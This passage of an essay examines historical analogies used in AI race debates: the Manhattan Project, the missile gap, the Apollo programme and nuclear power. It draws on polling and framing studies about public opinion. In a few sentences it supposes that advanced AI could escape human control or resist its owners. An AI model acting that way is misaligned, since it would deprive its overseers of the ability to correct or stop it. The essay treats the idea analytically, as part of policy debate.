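The argument about money no longer holds, and the one about urgency depends on whether the politicians are right. The difference in scientific understanding still matters, but for a different reason. Martin and Halina used it to show that a crash programme might waste its money. Companies have since built powerful systems without understanding them, which is a reason to worry about losing control. When physicists on the Manhattan Project feared that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, Hans Bethe could calculate that it wouldn't, but nobody can do an equivalent calculation for an advanced AI system.

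Martin and Halina find that the comparison holds on one point. The Manhattan Project's scientists built the bomb but had little say in how the government used it. In the Franck Report, a group of them in Chicago urged the government not to use it militarily and foresaw much of the arms race that followed. AI engineers may likewise have little influence over what armies and governments do with their work. But the scientists lost influence over the people who controlled the bomb. The bomb itself had no goals and couldn't resist its owner, so the Manhattan Project offers no precedent for a machine that escapes human control.

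Researchers on AI governance draw different conclusions from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology. Some look at the birth of the nuclear age, when scientists gave early warnings. More recent works often look at later arrangements, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, and the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Speakers can end the story in 1945 and use it as an example of winning a race, or continue to the treaty and use it as an example of rivals agreeing to limits.

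The later story also has a weakness as a comparison for AI. Inspectors can look for uranium and enrichment plants, which are hard to hide. They could perhaps count AI chips and data centres in the same way, but a finished model is a file that somebody can copy.

### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Less than six weeks later it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In November the Gaither Report, which a panel of experts had prepared for President Eisenhower, warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviets' favour. By the summer of 1958, the US Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred ICBMs, perhaps as early as 1959. A force that size might have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. John F. Kennedy made the gap a theme of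 his 1960 presidential campaign.

The missile gap favored the United States. According to a secret 1961 intelligence estimate, the Soviets had four ICBMs at a single site, while the United States had about forty. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear war plans at RAND, later described how the news undermined years of his work. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had bragged that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. American officials had believed his bluff, and the Army and Navy's doubts about the Air Force's figures had made little difference.

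Ellsberg had assumed that the Soviets wanted to conquer the world as Hitler had. He came to doubt this because they could have built far more missiles in the three years after their first test and had chosen not to.

The United States kept building missiles after officials learned that the country was not behind the Soviets, and by 1967 it had 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Supporters could justify some of these as a deterrent regardless of what the Soviets had, but Congress had grown used to paying for missiles while it believed the country was behind. This part of the episode is the most relevant to race language about AI, because it shows that a false alarm can start a programme that continues after officials learn the truth.

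The public's belief in a missile gap also has a parallel in the mistaken belief that China leads in AI, which Pew Research Center found to be common among Americans in 2026.

When DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment". Issues & Insights (2025), an American opinion site, agreed that the model might play the same role as the satellite, and called it a wake-up call for the government and for companies such as Google and OpenAI. Unlike most people who use the comparison, the site also urged AI developers to pay attention to the public's worries about jobs, security and misinformation.

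Sputnik was good evidence that the Soviets had a powerful rocket. The error was to infer from one rocket that they had hundreds of missiles. DeepSeek's model was similarly good evidence that a Chinese company had nearly caught up in one kind of AI. It was weak evidence of how many advanced chips China had, or whether its government intended to build superintelligence.

In other ways the comparison is poor. In 1958 only a few officials with access to secret intelligence could check claims about Soviet missiles. Anyone can now test the AI models that American and Chinese companies release, and independent groups publish results within days. Models that companies and armies keep private are harder to assess. The AI expert Missy Cummings has warned that countries can easily fake progress in AI, so that a rival spends heavily trying to match something that doesn't exist.

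Chinese companies train AI models a few months behind the best American ones, whereas the Soviets had a tenth as many ICBMs as the United States. Critics of the AI race therefore stretch the analogy when they cite the missile gap to suggest that the Chinese challenge is imaginary. The missile gap better supports demanding evidence about how far ahead or behind each side is, and about what the other side is trying to do.

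Critics can also choose their history selectively. In the mid-1950s the United States feared a "bomber gap" and expanded its fleet to more than 2,500 bombers, but the Soviets built only 93 of the long-range bomber that had caused the most alarm. The bomber gap, the missile gap and the German bomb were all false alarms. But American officials have also underestimated a rival. Many expected the Soviets to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but the Soviets tested one in 1949, four years after Hiroshima. A writer who picks three cases because the fears were mistaken can't use them to show how often such fears are mistaken. That would require a list of every feared race, including those in which the rival really was racing.

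### The Moon race

Chessen, who worked on AI policy as an American diplomat, and Martell, a former chief AI officer at the US Defense Department, agree with the commission that America should lead in AGI. But they think the government should copy the Apollo programme, which put astronauts on the Moon in 1969, rather than the Manhattan Project. Apollo cost a similar share of national income, but it was public and civilian, and it produced technology that companies could use. NASA also paid for scholarships, including one that allowed Martell's mother to earn a mathematics degree in 1962.

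They argue that a secret military AI programme would make Americans suspicious and push China into an arms race. The United States would also have to compete at vast building projects, which China does well. They say an open programme could spread AI through schools, hospitals and small businesses, pay for safety research and include diplomacy with China.

This is a rather peaceful picture of Apollo. In a recorded meeting in November 1962, Kennedy told NASA's administrator that he was not that interested in space and that the country was spending the money to beat the Soviets. Copying Apollo's openness would not remove the rivalry, and an audience that hears "Moon race" may notice the word "race" more than the scholarships. Kennedy did, however, propose a joint expedition to the Moon at the United Nations in September 1963, which speakers leave out when they use Apollo to argue that rivals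 can't cooperate on AI.

Apollo is also a poor example for the argument that a country in a race can't stop for safety without losing. In January 1967 a fire during a launch-pad test killed three astronauts. NASA did not fly a crew again until October 1968, more than 20 months later, and still reached the Moon first. The Soviets had lost a cosmonaut in April 1967 and delayed their own flights, so the pause might have set NASA back further against a rival that kept going.

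In June 1965, three weeks after Edward White's walk in space, Gallup found that 47% of Americans thought the United States was leading in space research and 24% thought Russia was. In 1961 the public had been evenly divided. Confidence in the United States had risen even though a Soviet cosmonaut had walked in space three months before White.

Semafor's *Americans less confident in leading AI than 1965 space race* (2025) contrasts the 47% with the just 15% who were confident that the United States would have the most advanced AI in a decade, in the survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project that Vigers and Lall also reported on. The two figures come from different questions. A person who thinks America leads now but doesn't know who will lead in 2035 would have counted towards the 47% but not the 15%.

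Pew's 2026 question is a closer match to the old one, because it asked which country was more advanced at the time.

| Who is ahead? | United States | Rival | Level | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space, 1961 | 38% | 38% | Not reported | 24% |
| Space, 1965 | 47% | 24% | 4% | 26% |
| AI, 2026 | 12% | 36% | 18% | 33% |

Some of the contrast comes from the answer options. In 1965 "level" was not one of them, so fewer people gave that answer. Even if everyone who called the countries level in 2026 had chosen the United States instead, only 30% would have put it ahead, so Americans do seem less confident about AI than they were about space. This may be partly because people could watch a spacewalk on the news, while few ever see the test scores that make up a lead in AI.

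Confidence in the programme didn't mean that people wanted to pay for it. In May 1961 Gallup told people that sending a man to the Moon would cost an estimated $40 billion, or about $225 per person. Only 33% wanted to spend that much and 58% did not. Roger Launius, a former chief historian of NASA, reviewed the polls of the 1960s and found that most Americans doubted Apollo was worth its cost, except at the time of the landing in July 1969.

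The American government pursued Apollo without majority support for the expense, but many people now remember it as a goal that united the country, and heroic accounts of AI rely on that memory. American leaders might also press ahead with AI, whatever the polls say about slowing down. However, a majority that fears for its safety may behave differently from one that objects to the expense, so the Apollo polls can't show how much public resistance an AI programme would survive.

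### Nuclear power

Nuclear power has the longest record of the four cases, with decades of both language and polls for researchers to follow. In *Media Discourse and Public Opinion on Nuclear Power* (1989), Gamson and Modigliani traced how the American media had presented it since 1945. They sorted material from television news, news magazines, editorial cartoons and opinion columns into "packages", each with a central idea and its own images and slogans.

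In the "progress" package, nuclear power was a test of society's commitment to technology and economic growth. In the "runaway" package, which resembles the Frankenstein frame in news about AI, people had created something they could not control and would eventually suffer for it. Other packages included "energy independence" from foreign oil, "public accountability", the charge that the industry put profit before safety, and "not cost effective".

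For about two decades the progress package had almost no competition. Del Pero (2015), in *‘We Are All Harrisburg’*, collects examples that would suit a speech about AI. President Truman thought God had given America the chance to build "one single human community", with unlimited material resources. Einstein compared atomic energy to the discovery of fire, and the writer E. B. White called it "stealing God's stuff", much as Prometheus had stolen from Zeus. Even the radical students who wrote the Port Huron Statement in 1962 hoped that nuclear energy would help break up "monster cities" into smaller communities.

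The package affected which events the media treated as news. In October 1966, part of the fuel melted in the Fermi reactor near Detroit, but the accident received little attention. Journalists had no established story about nuclear power running out of control, so they treated it as a technical fault. They had such a story by March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Big Think's *Going Nuclear*, by the communication researcher Matthew Nisbet, describes how the runaway and public accountability frames became dominant. Time magazine put the reactor on its cover with the headline "Nuclear Nightmare", and reporters looked for faults at other plants.

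The contrast isn't a clean test of framing, since Three Mile Island was also the more frightening event. For several days officials disagreed about the danger, and well over 100,000 people left their homes. But the change had begun before the accident. Del Pero gives four reasons for it:

- The environmental movement had made people more aware of pollution.
- Failures in the 1960s had weakened trust in experts and politicians.
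- The power companies had promised too much and misjudged future demand for electricity.
- New laws required companies to study environmental effects, and gave opponents ways to delay plants in court.

The government had also made itself hard to trust. Until the mid-1970s the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. A 1957 law limited companies' liability for an accident to $560 million because private insurers had refused to provide the cover.

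Public support for nuclear power fell over the same years. Boscarino reports that 69% of Americans supported building more nuclear plants in 1977, but only 34% did in May 1986, just after the Chernobyl disaster. Most of the drop came before Chernobyl, which had a smaller effect than Three Mile Island because so many people already opposed the plants. Opinion didn't turn decisively against nuclear power until the early 1980s, which suggests that both the accident at Three Mile Island and the years of coverage after it mattered.

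Gamson and Modigliani treated news coverage and public opinion as two parallel ways in which people make sense of an issue, and did not claim that the media simply caused these changes. They argued that the coverage helps explain several puzzles in the polls, such as why support fell before Three Mile Island, why it partly recovered once the burst of publicity was over, and why people who favoured nuclear power in general were less keen on a plant in their own community.

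Public opinion later recovered, although Nisbet wrote that the accident had permanently changed how people interpreted nuclear power. Favourable views passed 50% again in 2001 and reached 56% in 2006, after politicians began presenting nuclear power as a source of energy independence and later as an answer to climate change. After a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima plant in Japan in 2011, opposition in the United States rose from 41% to 52%.

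Supporters of faster AI development draw opposite lessons from nuclear power's decline. Andreessen argues that bad ideas about nuclear fission deprived society of a great technology, so people should resist similar ideas about AI. Chessen and Martell count only 11 deaths from nuclear power in the United States in 70 years, and blame the decline on lost trust. They conclude that AI needs openness and safety research, or the public will reject it.

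Both accounts may exaggerate the role of fear in nuclear power's decline. American orders for new reactors stopped in 1978, a year before the accident at Three Mile Island, and did not resume until the nuclear revival around 2010. High costs and slower growth in demand for electricity had already hurt the industry. Cheap natural gas hurt it again after 2010, when several companies withdrew applications for new reactors. The small number of deaths from nuclear power may mean that the danger was always slight, or that strict rules kept it slight.

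The history shows how competing frames fared over forty years, which no survey experiment can do. A hopeful frame that almost everyone accepted lost its dominance within about a decade. Warnings that had circulated for years became far more persuasive when an accident seemed to confirm them, much as the Hugging Face incident did for Engagious's second set of participants. The nuclear industry's promises of electricity "too cheap to meter" made its failures easier to mock, and companies that promise AI will cure most diseases run the same risk.

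The nuclear power example covers only one technology in one country, and nobody can know how opinion would have developed in the 1970s without the oil crisis or the Vietnam War. AI also differs from nuclear power in ways that affect opinion. Electricity from a reactor is the same as electricity from coal, so households never noticed what nuclear power did for them, whereas hundreds of millions of people use AI directly and may defend it after an accident. But a reactor accident leaves time for the public to change its mind and for regulators to respond, while a complete loss of control over AI might not.

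Data centres are the closest match to nuclear reactors. Both are large, expensive buildings that need local permission and burden their neighbours while the benefits go elsewhere. In the Annenberg survey, opposition to a nearby data centre rose sharply while views of AI's effect on the country hardly moved, which suggests that people judge the technology separately from the building near them.

### Experiments on historical comparisons

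The best evidence on whether analogies persuade people comes from foreign policy. In *Learning From Yesterday, Today*, Blair, Lendway and Schwartz (2024) ran three preregistered experiments in which 4,444 Americans read about a president's foreign policy decision. In some versions, the president justified the decision with a historical analogy. On average, the analogy raised the share of participants who thought the president had chosen the best strategy by 7.4 percentage points, compared with a version without one.

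Analogies worked better than a president's appeal to gut feeling, but no better than other reasoned arguments, such as the advice of experts. People may therefore respond to being given any reason, rather than to a historical example in particular. The analogies also affected how people judged the policy's chances of success, its costs and the president's personal qualities, all of which could matter to someone deciding whether to accept a risk.

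Earlier studies mostly found weak effects or none. In Chile, a comparison between police brutality and repression under the dictator Augusto Pinochet increased support for police reform only among people already inclined to support it, many of them on the left. Blair and colleagues tested a president's message about an unfamiliar crisis, on which people have few existing opinions. Many Americans have used AI and have views about it, so the effect could be smaller for AI.

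Analogies can backfire. In a Marist Poll survey of 2,544 American adults, Boscarino gave some respondents a general introduction to nuclear power and others one that mentioned past accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima. The reminders did not make most groups' attitudes significantly more negative, and Republicans who read them became more likely to support nuclear power and call it safe.

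Boscarino suggests that Republicans were defending a position they already held, since their party had long been more favourable to nuclear power. A similar reaction is less likely for AI while voters remain unsure where the parties stand. But if one party becomes clearly identified with building AI quickly, comparing AI to Chernobyl might make its supporters more enthusiastic about AI.

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of a historical analogy on opinions about AI. The closest is Zhang and Dafoe's test of their pro-national message. The message had no detectable effect, but the comparison with the Manhattan Project was only one part of it.

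Martin and Halina think the electrical grid is a closer comparison for AI. Companies built the grid piece by piece while people argued over who should control it, and it needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. They admit that the grid lacks flair, but it would make a useful contrast in a new experiment. An experimenter could describe the same AI programme to everyone, calling it a new Manhattan Project, a new Apollo or a new electrical grid, then ask how much danger people would accept to complete it. If the grid made people want the programme just as much but tolerate less danger, the more famous comparisons would add urgency rather than information.
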